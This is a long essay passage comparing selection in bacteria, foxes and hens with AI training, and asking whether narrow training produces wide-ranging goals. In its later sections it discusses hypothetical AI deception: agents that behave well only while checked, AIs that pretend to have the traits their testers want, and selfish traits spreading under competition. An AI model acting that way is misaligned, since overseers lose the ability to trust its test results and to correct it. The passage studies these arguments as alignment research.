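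The new measurements included many of the foods on which the bacteria had seemed to decline. Leiby and Marx counted the cases in which an evolved strain grew faster or slower than its ancestor. The figures for ordinary strains at 20,000 generations and for mutators at 50,000 were calculated by subtraction from their counts.

| | Generation 20,000: faster / slower | Generation 50,000: faster / slower |
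|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strains | 118 / 58 | 80 / 52 |
| Mutators | 47 / 41 | 39 / 115 |

At 20,000 generations, even the mutators, the strains that mutate fastest, had improved slightly more often than they had declined. By 50,000 generations, the mutators had declined in three quarters of cases, but the ordinary strains still showed more gains than losses. Leiby and Marx concluded that decay was the main cause of specialisation, since the losses came late and were concentrated in the mutators.

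Random changes to a protein often make it less stable, and cooler conditions can compensate for that. Leiby and Marx regrew the 50,000-generation strains at 30°C instead of the 37°C used throughout the experiment. Mutators regained growth in 35 of the 61 cases in which they had completely lost the ability to grow on a food, compared with 6 of 23 cases for ordinary strains. So many mutators still had the machinery for using those foods, though it was damaged.

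Some losses do fit Cooper and Lenski's account. All twelve populations lost the ability to grow on ribose early on, and Cooper and several colleagues later found that deleting the ribose genes makes the cells slightly fitter on glucose. In *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations*, Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001) also found that growth declined at unusually high and low temperatures. They attributed this decline to trade-offs, because mutators did not lose more growth than the others. But improving on glucose did surprisingly little harm to the bacteria's growth on other foods in general.

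In *The Origins of Specialization* (2014), a commentary on the new results, Cooper recalls that when he was a graduate student, a colleague assured him that the lines must have become streamlined specialists. He doubted it. A cell that eats only glucose still has to build all its components from it, so selection continues to protect the pathways that do the building. Some of the reactions that break down other foods use the same intermediate chemicals, so much of the cell's chemistry stays in use on a diet of one sugar.

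The bacteria may also have had some access to foods that the experiment did not supply. *E. coli* releases some acetate as it grows on glucose, and the evolved strains release about twice as much as their ancestor. By generation 20,000, growth had improved most consistently on acetate. Four strains from different populations gained the ability to grow within 48 hours on succinate and two related compounds, which the ancestor could use only after a much longer delay. Leiby and Marx suspect that cells excrete these compounds or release them when they burst. In one population, the bacteria split into two lineages that have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. One grows quickly on glucose but tends to burst after the glucose runs out, and the other lives partly on the remains. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* notes that nobody expected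 this in such a simple, well-mixed environment.

### The population that learned to eat citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, the compound that makes lemons sour, in much larger amounts than glucose. It is there to help the cells take up iron. *E. coli* has the enzymes to use citrate and a protein that can bring it into the cell, but the gene for this protein is normally switched off when oxygen is present. Biologists treat the inability to grow on citrate in air as one of the species' distinguishing traits.

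In January 2003, one flask became unusually cloudy. A lineage in it had begun to eat citrate after about 31,000 generations, and the population had grown several times as dense as before. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, restarted evolution from frozen samples of this population to see whether the change would happen again. It did so occasionally, and only in samples from generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier mutation had apparently made the change possible, though it did not itself let the cells use citrate. Later work found that an accidental duplication had placed a copy of the citrate transport gene next to a switch that is active in air.

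Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, pointed out that after 30 years only one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability to use citrate in the presence of oxygen. This rarity is striking because citrate was a large food source, present in every flask from the first day. A useful ability can take a very long time to appear if several mutations have to come first.

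In the citrate case, selection favored cells that could use something Lenski had included for another purpose. The environment was simple, as he described it, but it contained one more possible food than he had expected. Although the cells' new ability went beyond using glucose, it still concerned the contents of the flask. No lineage acquired an elaborate skill for using a resource that was neither in the liquid nor a by-product of the cells.

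### What a narrow history does to breadth

There is a fairly good case that a long history in a narrow domain tends to produce specialists. The tapeworm lost whole organs, and most of the bacteria that mutate fastest became worse at growing on nearly every food except glucose. Narrow ways of life are also common. Elizabeth Bernays and Michael Graham (1988) estimated that fewer than one in ten species of plant-eating insect feeds on more than three families of plants, and plant-eating insects make up a large share of all animal species. Human beings are the exception. People notice the human case first because they are the ones asking the question, which makes it a poor guide to what selection usually produces.

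Counting species exaggerates the success of specialists, though. A hundred species of beetle, each living on its own plant, can share a forest with one species of bear, so any list of species will include many specialists. Rats, crows, pigs and cockroaches are generalists, and all of them are thriving.

The bacteria also show that specialisation can be slow. After 50,000 generations in which selection did nothing to maintain most of the unused abilities, ordinary strains still had most of them. *E. coli* came to the flask with thousands of genes from its long past in animals' guts and elsewhere, and a narrow domain did not simply erase them. The evidence better supports a more limited claim, that selection in a narrow domain does not favour new breadth.

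An open environment does not always produce breadth either. Termites, lions and baboons lived on the same African grasslands as human ancestors, but none of them developed interests as broad as ours, and the termites' descendants still eat grass and wood. Breadth depends on how much of the surroundings affects reproduction, which varies with the animal as well as the place. A person who can navigate by the stars may survive a journey, for example, but a termite gains nothing from the night sky. As human ancestors became better at making tools and dealing with one another, more of the grassland came to affect their success, so their environment was open partly because of their own abilities.

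*Simultaneous optimization of lignocellulosic sugar catabolism via systematic laboratory evolution* reports an experiment in which bacteria evolved on several sugars at once, under different rules. Where cultures could move on to the next round without using up all the sugar, the strains lost the ability to grow on xylose alone. Under two other sets of rules, strains grew better on xylose, and under one of these, growth on another sugar, arabinose, rose as much as threefold. All the cultures had more than one sugar available, but the outcome depended on whether they needed to use the additional sugars.

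This strengthens the open-environment disanalogy but also qualifies it. A varied environment leads selection to favour varied abilities or drives only if the variety affects the score. Many things affected the score in human evolution, but very few do in a chess program's training. On the evidence of the parasites and bacteria, anyone who predicts that a chess program will develop wide-ranging goals needs to identify a source for them other than selection by the score.

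### Narrow jobs that need wide training

Few useful jobs, however, are as self-contained as chess, and a job that is easy to describe can take broad knowledge to do well. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can learn mostly from known proteins. But a system that writes software has to understand what its customers mean, which takes some knowledge of business, law, and ordinary life, and one that drives a lorry has to anticipate what a child beside a parked car will do. Cooper's remark about glucose applies here too, since the cell needed most of its chemistry to live on that single sugar.

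If so, the example of specialists is reassuring only about AI systems whose training is narrow, and the size of a system's job is just a rough guide to how narrow its training was. Anyone who hopes to replace one general AI with many limited services would have to check how much of the world each service had to learn about.

The difference between learning about something and being rewarded for pursuing it partly answers this. The lorry-driving system may have to predict what children want, but it could do that without wanting any of the same things, just as a fox that predicts rabbits well does not develop a taste for grass. Its inner goals would more plausibly concern gaps in traffic, smooth braking and distance from moving objects, because these went along with a good score. That would still be a wider set of goals than a chess program's, and some would involve people.

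The effect of narrow selection also depends on the starting point. Lenski's bacteria were already generalists when he confined them to glucose, and tens of thousands of generations later the ordinary strains had lost little. A developer who trains a broadly capable system on one job is in a similar position. The tapeworm's long decline in a host's intestine is therefore the wrong comparison, and the bacteria give no reason to expect that a short period of narrow training would remove abilities the system already had.

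## Foxes and hens bred for one trait

Lenski chose the flask and the sugar, but an animal breeder also chooses the parents, and can change the selection criterion if the animals turn out badly. If that control makes a large difference, human evolution, which had no breeder, is a poor guide to what AI developers should expect. In two experiments, one on foxes and one on hens, people selected animals by a single criterion, and the animals also changed in ways that nobody had selected for.

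### Belyaev's foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness. Domestic animals of many species have features their wild relatives lack, such as white patches, floppy ears, curled tails and the ability to breed in any season. Belyaev suspected that early herders had selected mainly for tolerance of people and that the other features had followed. He reasoned that the genes controlling an animal's hormones and brain chemistry affect both its temper and how its body develops, so selecting for tameness would change the body too.

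Belyaev died in 1985, and his colleague Lyudmila Trut continued the experiment. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the test. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, once in its cage and once in an enclosure where it could go to other pups instead. The team repeated this every month until the pup was six or seven months old, and then graded it. Foxes that fled or bit went into Class III, those that tolerated handling but showed no friendliness into Class II, and those that wagged their tails and whined at people into Class I. In the sixth generation the team had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do.

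Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. In later years the team typically bred no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes and allowed them only short, timed contact with people, so that any change would come from their genes. The share of elite pups was 18% by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. The foxes had reached 58 generations by early 2017, according to Trut's later article *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

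Some of the other changes were closely connected with tameness. After 12 generations, the foxes' blood contained just over half the normal level of corticosteroids, which are stress hormones, and by generations 28 to 30 the level had halved again. Ordinary farm pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks, but the selected pups began at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people.

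Other changes had no obvious connection with tameness. White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails. Shorter legs and misaligned jaws appeared after 15 to 20 generations. Snouts became shorter and wider, and males' skulls became more like females'. The foxes matured about a month earlier and had on average one more pup per litter. A few vixens mated outside the normal season, which fur farmers had tried to achieve for decades, but no pup from these matings survived to adulthood.

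### The challenge to the fox story

The foxes in Belyaev's experiment came from farm stock, although popular accounts often say that he turned wild foxes into something like dogs. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced them to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur since the late nineteenth century. In 1928 a promoter of the trade supplied 65 pairs from the island to start a Russian industry. Other researchers examined the mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring, of 24 foxes from the experiment and found that all of it was of Canadian origin. The island's foxes were already unusually friendly, and some had white patches.

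Lord and colleagues also doubt that there is a general "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that selection for tameness brings with it. They require each trait to pass three tests. It must appear or become much more common when selection for tameness begins, it must be more frequent in the selected animals than in others, and within the selected group the tamer individuals must be likelier to have it. They compared eight species, including the fox, and found none that met all three. For the foxes they collected these frequencies:

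| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The difference in ears is negligible, and nobody had reported whether tamer foxes were more likely to have any of the three traits. The differences in coats and tails are large, but chance could have caused them. Belyaev's foxes descended from a small number of animals, and in a small population a variant can become common because a few parents happened to carry it.

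The same journal published two replies, Melinda Zeder's *Straw Foxes* and one in which Dominic Wright and his co-authors disputed how Lord and colleagues had defined the syndrome. Part of the historical criticism does not apply to Trut, who had written in 1999 that the founders came from a fur farm and were already tamer than wild foxes. The table also compares two groups of farm foxes, so their shared Canadian ancestry cannot explain the difference between them. But Trut had only one tame line to report on, and a chance change in one line can look exactly like an effect of selection.

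Later research has weakened some claims more than others. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (2021) found, from small samples, that selected and unselected farm foxes have similar skulls, and that both differ more from wild foxes. Life on a fur farm may therefore have changed the skull before anyone selected for tameness. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* (2023) reports that a dog's pigmentation does not predict its level of the stress hormone cortisol, though Belyaev's idea would suggest some connection. In contrast, *Facial shape differences between rats selected for tame and aggressive behaviors* reports an effect on the face in a second species. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) offers a rival explanation, attributing whatever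 traits domestic animals share to the ways domestication upset the breeding of wild animals.

Nobody in this dispute denies that the foxes became tame or that they inherit their tameness. Lord and colleagues accept that selection changed how the pups develop socially. The traits in doubt are those furthest from tameness, such as coats, tails and skulls.

### How selection on one trait moves another

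Breeders call a change in an unselected trait a *correlated response* when it happens because the trait shares genes with the one they are selecting. Its expected size in one generation is

*i* × *h*₁ × *h*₂ × *r* × *s*₂

The selection intensity *i* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average in the selected trait, in standard deviations. The terms *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. A trait's heritability is roughly the share of the differences between animals that offspring inherit. The genetic correlation *r*, between −1 and 1, measures how far the genes that raise one trait also raise the other, and *s*₂ is the standard deviation of the second trait.

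For example, if breeders keep the tamest 5% of males and 20% of females, as in Trut's figures, the chosen males are on average 2.06 standard deviations tamer than the average male, and the chosen females are 1.40 standard deviations tamer than the average female. Each sex contributes half the genes, so *i* is the average of the two, 1.73. In the 1960s Belyaev's team exchanged newborn pups and embryos between mothers of different temperaments, and concluded that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how foxes react to an experimenter. So *h*₁ is √0.35, or 0.59.

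The second trait can be the level of a stress hormone, set at 100 units on average with a standard deviation of 20. Suppose that its heritability is 0.25, so that *h*₂ is 0.5, and that its genetic correlation with tameness is −0.4. The expected change per generation is

1.73 × 0.59 × 0.5 × (−0.4) × 20 ≈ −4.1 units

Over 12 generations, if nothing else changed, the level would fall by 49 units, to about half its starting value. That is close to what Trut measured, but only because the assumed values were chosen to produce that result. Still, the example shows that a moderate correlation can produce a large side effect. With a correlation of −0.1 the level would fall by only 12 units, and with no correlation it would stay the same.

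Stricter selection raises *i*, which speeds up the gain in tameness and every side effect in the same proportion. The formula cannot predict changes in a trait that nobody has thought of measuring, because estimating *r* requires records of both traits in many related animals. Even good estimates go out of date, since selection itself changes heritabilities and correlations.

Trut considered a different explanation for the odd coats and jaws, which was that strong selection on any trait that depends on many genes might upset an animal's development and cause random abnormalities. She rejected it because domestic animals of different species change in such similar ways, but Lord and colleagues dispute that similarity. According to *The taming of the neural crest*, most domesticated mammals show only some of the supposed syndrome, and the dog and the fox, which are fairly close relatives, show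 the most.

### Muir's hens

Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death. Egg farms usually deal with this by trimming their beaks and dimming the lights. In 1982 the American geneticist William Muir began an experiment to see whether breeding could solve the problem instead. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports the results. Muir caged hens with the same father together, nine to a cage, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each family according to how the whole cage did.

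Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens living alone, which had no cagemates to peck them. Most of the improvement came by the third generation. Annual egg production per hen placed in the cages rose from 91 to 237, mainly because the hens lived longer, though surviving hens also laid more often.

A breeder who keeps the best individual layers can end up with fewer eggs. Suppose a gene variant makes a hen more likely to drive others from the feeder. She eats better and lays 10 more eggs a year, but each of her eight cage-mates lays 3 fewer. If the breeder ranks hens by their own eggs, she is 10 ahead, and the variant spreads. But her cage as a whole lays 14 fewer eggs (10 − 8 × 3), so a breeder who ranks cages will tend to reject hers. Housing relatives together makes ranking by cage more effective, because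 a hen with the variant is then likely to live with others that have it, and they all harm one another. Hamilton's rule describes the same effect, with the harm from a behaviour falling on animals that share the genes for it.

Muir took a second sample from the same commercial stock twenty years after the first. In that time, the company had kept selecting its hens by how well each one laid in a cage of her own. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe his comparison of the lines in cages of twelve, without trimming their beaks.

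| Line | How it was bred | Dead by 58 weeks of age |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Each hen's output, alone in a cage | 89% |
| Unselected | No selection since the first sample | 54% |
| Muir's | Output of the whole family cage | 20% |

The commercial line laid the most eggs when each hen lived alone, and Muir's line laid the most in cages of twelve. The company's test had measured egg-laying correctly for the conditions it used, but farmers kept the hens in different ones.

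Stealing food from cage-mates cannot explain why the commercial line became so dangerous, because a hen alone in a cage has no cage-mates. The aggression is more likely a correlated response to selection for laying, perhaps through hormones that affect both laying and temper. The evidence is mixed. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* mentions one study in which selection for more and earlier eggs made hens more dominant and aggressive, and another in which the more efficient hens were less aggressive. Muir's comparison involved a single commercial line, so chance may have contributed here too.

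Muir and colleagues describe an experiment that selected quail for weight while housing them in cages of sixteen. Selection produced no significant gain when the cage-mates were unrelated. When they were half-siblings, the gain was about ten times as large, and fewer birds died from fighting and cannibalism (6.6% instead of 8.5%). In an earlier experiment, according to *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, the breeders used a sensible criterion, each quail's own growth, but 23 cycles of selection did not make the birds heavier and increased deaths.

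No lineage of bacteria in Lenski's flasks acquired a skill for dealing with anything missing from the flask, but the company's selection probably made its commercial hens more likely to attack cage-mates, even though they were tested without any. The hens already had this tendency because chickens had inherited pecking from ancestors that lived in flocks. Selection in a narrow domain can therefore change an animal's behaviour towards things outside that domain if the animal already has that behaviour when selection begins.

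### Whether AI development resembles breeding

People choose which AI systems to build, much as breeders choose which animals to breed, but *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection will act on AI whether or not anyone wants it to. Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread more than others. AI systems differ in their abilities and goals, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies copy whatever succeeds.

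Hendrycks imagines companies that give their AI agents different limits. One agent must never break the law, and another only has to avoid getting caught. The second has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and competitors will imitate it. He calls traits that spread this way "selfish", meaning only that they help a system spread at people's expense, whatever the system intends.

A developer can still refuse to build the second agent. Hendrycks answers that someone else will build it, and that people who select an AI for its competitiveness act as instruments of natural selection. He adds that once a society depends on a system, it is often too late to select against the system's faults. He says anyone who thinks natural selection will be negligible has to show either that it will not occur or that it will be weak because AI changes slowly, few kinds of AI exist, or competition is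 mild.

His forecast about motives is almost the reverse of what happened to humans. If some AIs can edit their own values, he expects those that value their own spread above everything else to displace the others, because caring about beauty or friendship would be a disadvantage. They would resemble Yudkowsky's imagined creature that wants only to reproduce. Samuelson and Swinkels's model gives this some support, at least for agents that foresee the consequences of their actions. But the forecast requires AIs that can rewrite themselves and intense competition among them, neither of which applies to a chess program in training.

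The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Lewontin's conditions apply whoever or whatever does the selecting, so dog breeding satisfies them just as well as the evolution of wolves. Breeders selected many dogs for meekness and killed or refused to breed the aggressive ones. Dogs competed for places in the next generation, and obedient dogs were more likely to win them.

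Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. When they wrote, GPT-4 was current, and people decided which successor to develop and release. They do not claim that domesticated systems are safe, since breeders have produced attack dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be very dangerous, but they deny that ordinary commercial competition creates this danger. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators punish accidents.

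The hens count somewhat against both positions. The company controlled every hen's reproduction and presumably did not want its hens to kill one another, but the selected line was the most lethal of the three. So control over reproduction does not guarantee that the traits the breeder wants are the ones that spread. As Hendrycks would expect, the company chose its criterion to sell hens in a competitive market. But Muir's gentler line laid more eggs in shared cages, which made it the better product there, so competition had not forced anyone to accept violent hens.

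Their sharpest disagreement is about deception. Hendrycks argues that no training objective can remove all of it, because an agent can choose to behave well only while someone is checking. He gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness from its selectors, so Hendrycks assumes what he should explain. They add that even if deceptive AIs became a little more selfish in each generation, the designers would have many opportunities to notice.

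This is a fair objection to the idea that selection against selfishness creates selfishness. But an unwanted trait can also begin as a correlated response to selection for another trait, without any concealment. The commercial hens passed their test every time because they were tested alone. There is also reason to doubt Boudry and Friederich's confidence that designers would respond, since egg farmers had long known about the pecking and mostly responded by trimming beaks.

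### What the choice of criterion is worth

Unlike natural selection, a breeder can notice a bad side effect and change the test. Muir still selected for more eggs but measured them by cage instead of by hen, and most of the deaths stopped within five generations. Such a correction requires someone to look at the animals in the conditions where they will live and to pay for a better test. Testing hens in single-bird cages is easier in one way, because it is hard to tell which hen in a shared cage laid which egg.

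A breeder can choose the criterion without knowing what the side effects will be. Boudry and Friederich point out that for most of history breeders knew nothing of the molecules involved, and that their crops occasionally turned poisonous, as some varieties of potato did. They mean this as reassurance that people have managed opaque technologies before, but it is equally a warning that people often learned about side effects by suffering them. Measuring the effects of selection helps only to a degree. When Muir and his colleagues selected quail on estimates of each bird's effect on its own growth and on its cage-mates' growth, the gains fell short of what theory predicted. They think errors in the estimated correlations were the likely cause.

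A breeder doesn't see motives directly either. A fox may let an experimenter stroke it because it likes people, because it isn't afraid of them, or because it wants the food in the hand, and it would get the same score in each case. Trut could say more only because she also measured hormones, recorded when fear began and watched what the foxes did outside the test. Tame pups snarled fiercely at one another when they competed for a person's attention, so breeding for friendliness to humans had not made them gentle in general.

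Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AI developers, like Belyaev, do not see motives directly, but developers have some tools he lacked. They can run exact copies of a system through thousands of situations, and they can choose the text it learns from as well as the score. But unlike a fox, a sufficiently capable AI might work out what its testers want and pretend to have those traits. Boudry and Friederich note that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. A developer can therefore trust tests of such a program much as Trut trusted hers, provided that the tests include the conditions in which people will use it.

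## Evolution or a single lifetime as the comparison with training

Selective breeding changes foxes and hens only from one generation to the next. An animal also learns during its own life, through changes in its brain, and some critics of the argument from evolution think that training is more like this learning. If they are right, we should expect adults to care about many things, because a child's brain responds to many kinds of reward in a varied world.

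### Two ways to match biology with AI

Yudkowsky, Soares, and Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to the training run and a human being to the trained system. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, proposed a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In his example, engineers write code to train a program to play Pac-Man. The human genome corresponds to that code, a person's learning from birth onwards to the training run, and the adult's way of thinking and acting to the trained program. Natural selection corresponds to the engineers, who choose the learning method and the reward function and then start the run.

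| | Evolution mapping | Lifetime mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Natural selection over many generations | One person's learning |
| What it adjusts | The genome | Connections in the brain |
| Score | Copies of genes | Pleasure, pain and errors of prediction |
| Trained system | A human being | An adult's knowledge, habits and values |

Byrnes's case rests on a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. In his definition, the evolution analogy requires an automated search to do most of the AI's design, so that nobody knows how the result works. The AI must also be able to think without the search still running, just as a person can think without evolving further. He thinks AGI is unlikely to meet all of these conditions. Engineers learned to build aircraft by studying birds and aerodynamics, not by breeding body plans,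 and people invented all the well-known learning methods. An automated search is good at finding programs that need little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises lorries in photographs. Learning methods need a lot of computation to run and rest on a few simple principles, so he expects people to go on designing them.

Large language models fit the evolution analogy better than this forecast suggests. People designed the learning method, but nobody designed the procedures inside a trained model, and its internal numbers usually stay fixed while it answers questions. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues for the comparison with evolution because deep learning has separate phases of training and use, while human learning does not. Training a broadly capable model also takes an entire Internet's worth of text, while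 a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that, presumably because selection had already prepared its brain. So training may have to supply both what evolution gave our species and what upbringing gives each of us, in which case neither evolution nor a single lifetime is quite the right comparison.

The disagreement is easier to judge one difference at a time.

### What each process can adjust

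Natural selection changes a genome, the genome builds a brain, and the brain then learns. The companion website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four letters, or two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Bente Pakkenberg and her colleagues estimated in 2003 that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, has about 150 trillion synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another. With about 25,000 synapses for every bit, the genome cannot list the connections of an adult brain. It can only set rules for growing a brain, a way of learning, and some signals for the brain to learn from.

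Gradient descent adjusts the network itself. After each batch of text, it calculates how a small change to each parameter, an adjustable number in the network, would have affected the score. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the human genome.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, conclude that the evolution mapping confuses training a network with training a method that will itself train a network. In the second task, it is unsurprising if the network's quirks are hard to predict from the outermost objective, but that tells us little about a network whose score and data we know. The simulated foragers were an example of the second task, because an outer search chose their reward function and each agent then learned for itself. Most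 AI developers write the reward function directly, or learn it from people's judgements, and then train a single large system.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the genome is a bottleneck but draw a gloomier conclusion from it. Selection can build only what a small genome can specify, so it strongly favours simple solutions. Seeming like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, and genes that made people real friends were a simple way to make them seem like good ones. Genes also could not encode a complete guide to lying, which helps explain why some people care about honesty for its own sake. Gradient descent can instill an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could produce a convincing friend without any friendship behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect that an AI trained in exactly our ancestors' conditions would still not turn out like us.

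Their argument is about whether an AI would have good motives. The extra room in a network suggests that its motives would be less broad. A genome cannot specify what each animal should do in each place, so a general motive such as curiosity is useful. A large network trained on one task has far more room for specific responses, and in the model of Hubinger and colleagues, training tends to produce ready-made habits rather than internal search when there are few kinds of situation.

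### How often feedback comes

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope compares the speeds of learning and selection. He assumes, conservatively, that a brain changes twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, so each person's brain changes about 1.2 billion times for every step of selection. When the person dies, everything their brain has learned is lost except what they have passed on to others.

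According to Pope, nothing in AI development has this structure. Developers use small models to tune the process, then put most of their computing power into one large run. Some researchers have tried learning on two levels, as in model-agnostic meta-learning, where the inner level used 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance. Pope doubts that a much larger imbalance would ever be efficient.

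Selection also gives very little information at each step, because it responds to whether a variant spreads, not to what was good or bad about any particular act. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, presents both sides of the dispute over how much this matters. The optimist, Simplicia, argues that a sparse signal leaves the result to the accidents of ancestral life, whereas trainers can correct billions of particular outputs. The pessimist, Doomimir, replies that our ancestors would also have looked as if they were pursuing inclusive fitness, so a close fit during training does not show what will happen later. Simplicia answers that aliens who watched our ancestors could have predicted that civilised people would care about sex, sugar and fun. Perhaps they could, but we are judging that with the outcome already known.

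Narrow tasks often give very dense feedback. A program that predicts protein shapes can compare each part of its answer with a measured shape. A chess program that learns only from wins and losses gets much less information from each game, but it can play far more games than any animal has offspring. If the economists' models are right, such plentiful feedback leaves less need for drives.

Pope's essay mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas while its developers' methods of controlling its goals stop working. People who expect this often point to the sudden success of human beings. Pope attributes that success to culture. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned reached the next, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. He adds that people became versatile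 by collecting knowledge about more and more subjects, not through a small change in the brain. On that account, an AI should not suddenly become versatile unless its training data also becomes more varied.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, gave Pope's essay a $50,000 first prize in September 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote a critical reply, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. He points out that Pope claims only that human history can't support anyone's forecast, because culture fully explains the jump in human abilities. Pope's argument therefore needs the cultural explanation to be complete, and *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* gives a reason to doubt that it is. Many animals already pass information to their young without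 genes, through teaching, hormones or structures such as beaver dams. If getting around the genome is so easy and useful, it is odd that no species gained such a large advantage from it before humans did.

### Whether training can attach a goal to a concept

Pope thinks selection never produced a desire to spread one's genes because a person can want only what they have some idea of. Selection needs differences between individuals, and none of our ancestors had the concept of inclusive fitness, so none could have valued it more than others did. Hubinger and colleagues had described a similar obstacle in 2019. Early humans could not have discovered DNA from what they saw and heard, so their genes would have had to supply an understanding of it. A liking for food needs much less genetic information, because people can see and taste food.

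Our ancestors did have an idea of children and grandchildren, however, and presumably some wanted them more than others did. Selection could have made this wish stronger than every other, but it did not. The lack of a concept of genes explains why nobody was born wanting to spread them, but not why the wish for descendants competes with so many other motives. For that we still need something like the economists' explanation, that wanting descendants is of little use to someone who cannot tell what leads to them.

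Language models learn from text that is full of human values, so they have the concepts that their trainers care about. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, another of Pope's essays, discusses Yudkowsky's example of ice cream. Evolution could not select against wanting ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas researchers can penalise an AI for the things they do not want. Yudkowsky thinks that gradient descent is a blunter tool than evolution and that aligning an AI with it will be harder.

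A system that has the right concept may still learn a different goal. According to the page about brittle proxies on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the data used to train chatbots fits two goals equally well: being useful to people and getting people to say the chatbot is useful. If both goals always earn the same score, training cannot select for one over the other, just as it could not select for doors over red objects in the maze.

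The same reasoning implies a limit on what a narrow system could come to want. A network that has only ever seen chess positions has no concept of money or companionship, so training cannot make it want either. Lacking the concept is a more basic obstacle than lacking a reward. A system trained on text does not face this obstacle, even if its task is narrow, because it has learned about nearly everything people write about.

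### What each mapping implies for narrow training

If we compare training to evolution, a single criterion did produce many drives, but we can't infer that narrow training would do the same in AI, because our ancestors' domain was open. The comparison with a single lifetime doesn't support the inference either, because a child's brain doesn't learn from reproduction or any other single criterion. It develops many goals by learning from many rewards, such as sweetness, warmth, pain, company and novelty, in a varied world of plants, weather, relatives and strangers.

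If training is compared with a single lifetime, the human equivalent of training only on chess would be a child with one source of pleasure who had never left one room. Human lives provide no evidence about such a case, so they don't support the strong conclusion that narrow training may produce wide-ranging goals. The child might develop several interests, since people come to value things that lead to a reward, as many do with money, but those interests would be limited to things in the room.

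Even so, the lifetime mapping isn't reassuring in general. Byrnes expects engineers to start with whatever reward function is easy and obvious and improve it by trial and error, and he sees very difficult problems with inner goals under either mapping. The point above also doesn't cover every model trained for a narrow job. A company may take a language model that has already learned from much of the Internet and train it further on one task. The lifetime mapping would compare that model to an adult who brings a lifetime of other interests to a new job.

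### Where people's values part from their rewards

Adults do not simply pursue whatever stimulates their reward circuits. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest pleasure their brain can produce but killed a member of their family, because they value the relative and not just the pleasure that the relative's company once gave them. Pope describes this too as a mismatch between an inner goal and an outer reward. The weak conclusion, that a single outer objective need not produce the same inner goal, therefore still holds when training is compared with a single lifetime instead of evolution. The lifetime comparison also provides more evidence for it, since our species evolved only once but billions of people have grown up.

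A participant in one LessWrong discussion extends the point by imagining a demigod called Ev who designs the first humans on the savannah and wants them to have many descendants. She gives them a good learning method and sensible rewards, such as pain for injuries and pleasure in sweet food, then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. They go on to care about the position of Jupiter, explore imaginary worlds in video games, and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. These results would surprise Ev even though she chose every reward herself. So a designer who chooses the reward function carefully may still fail to foresee what a system will care about, at least once the system can invent things that did not exist during training.

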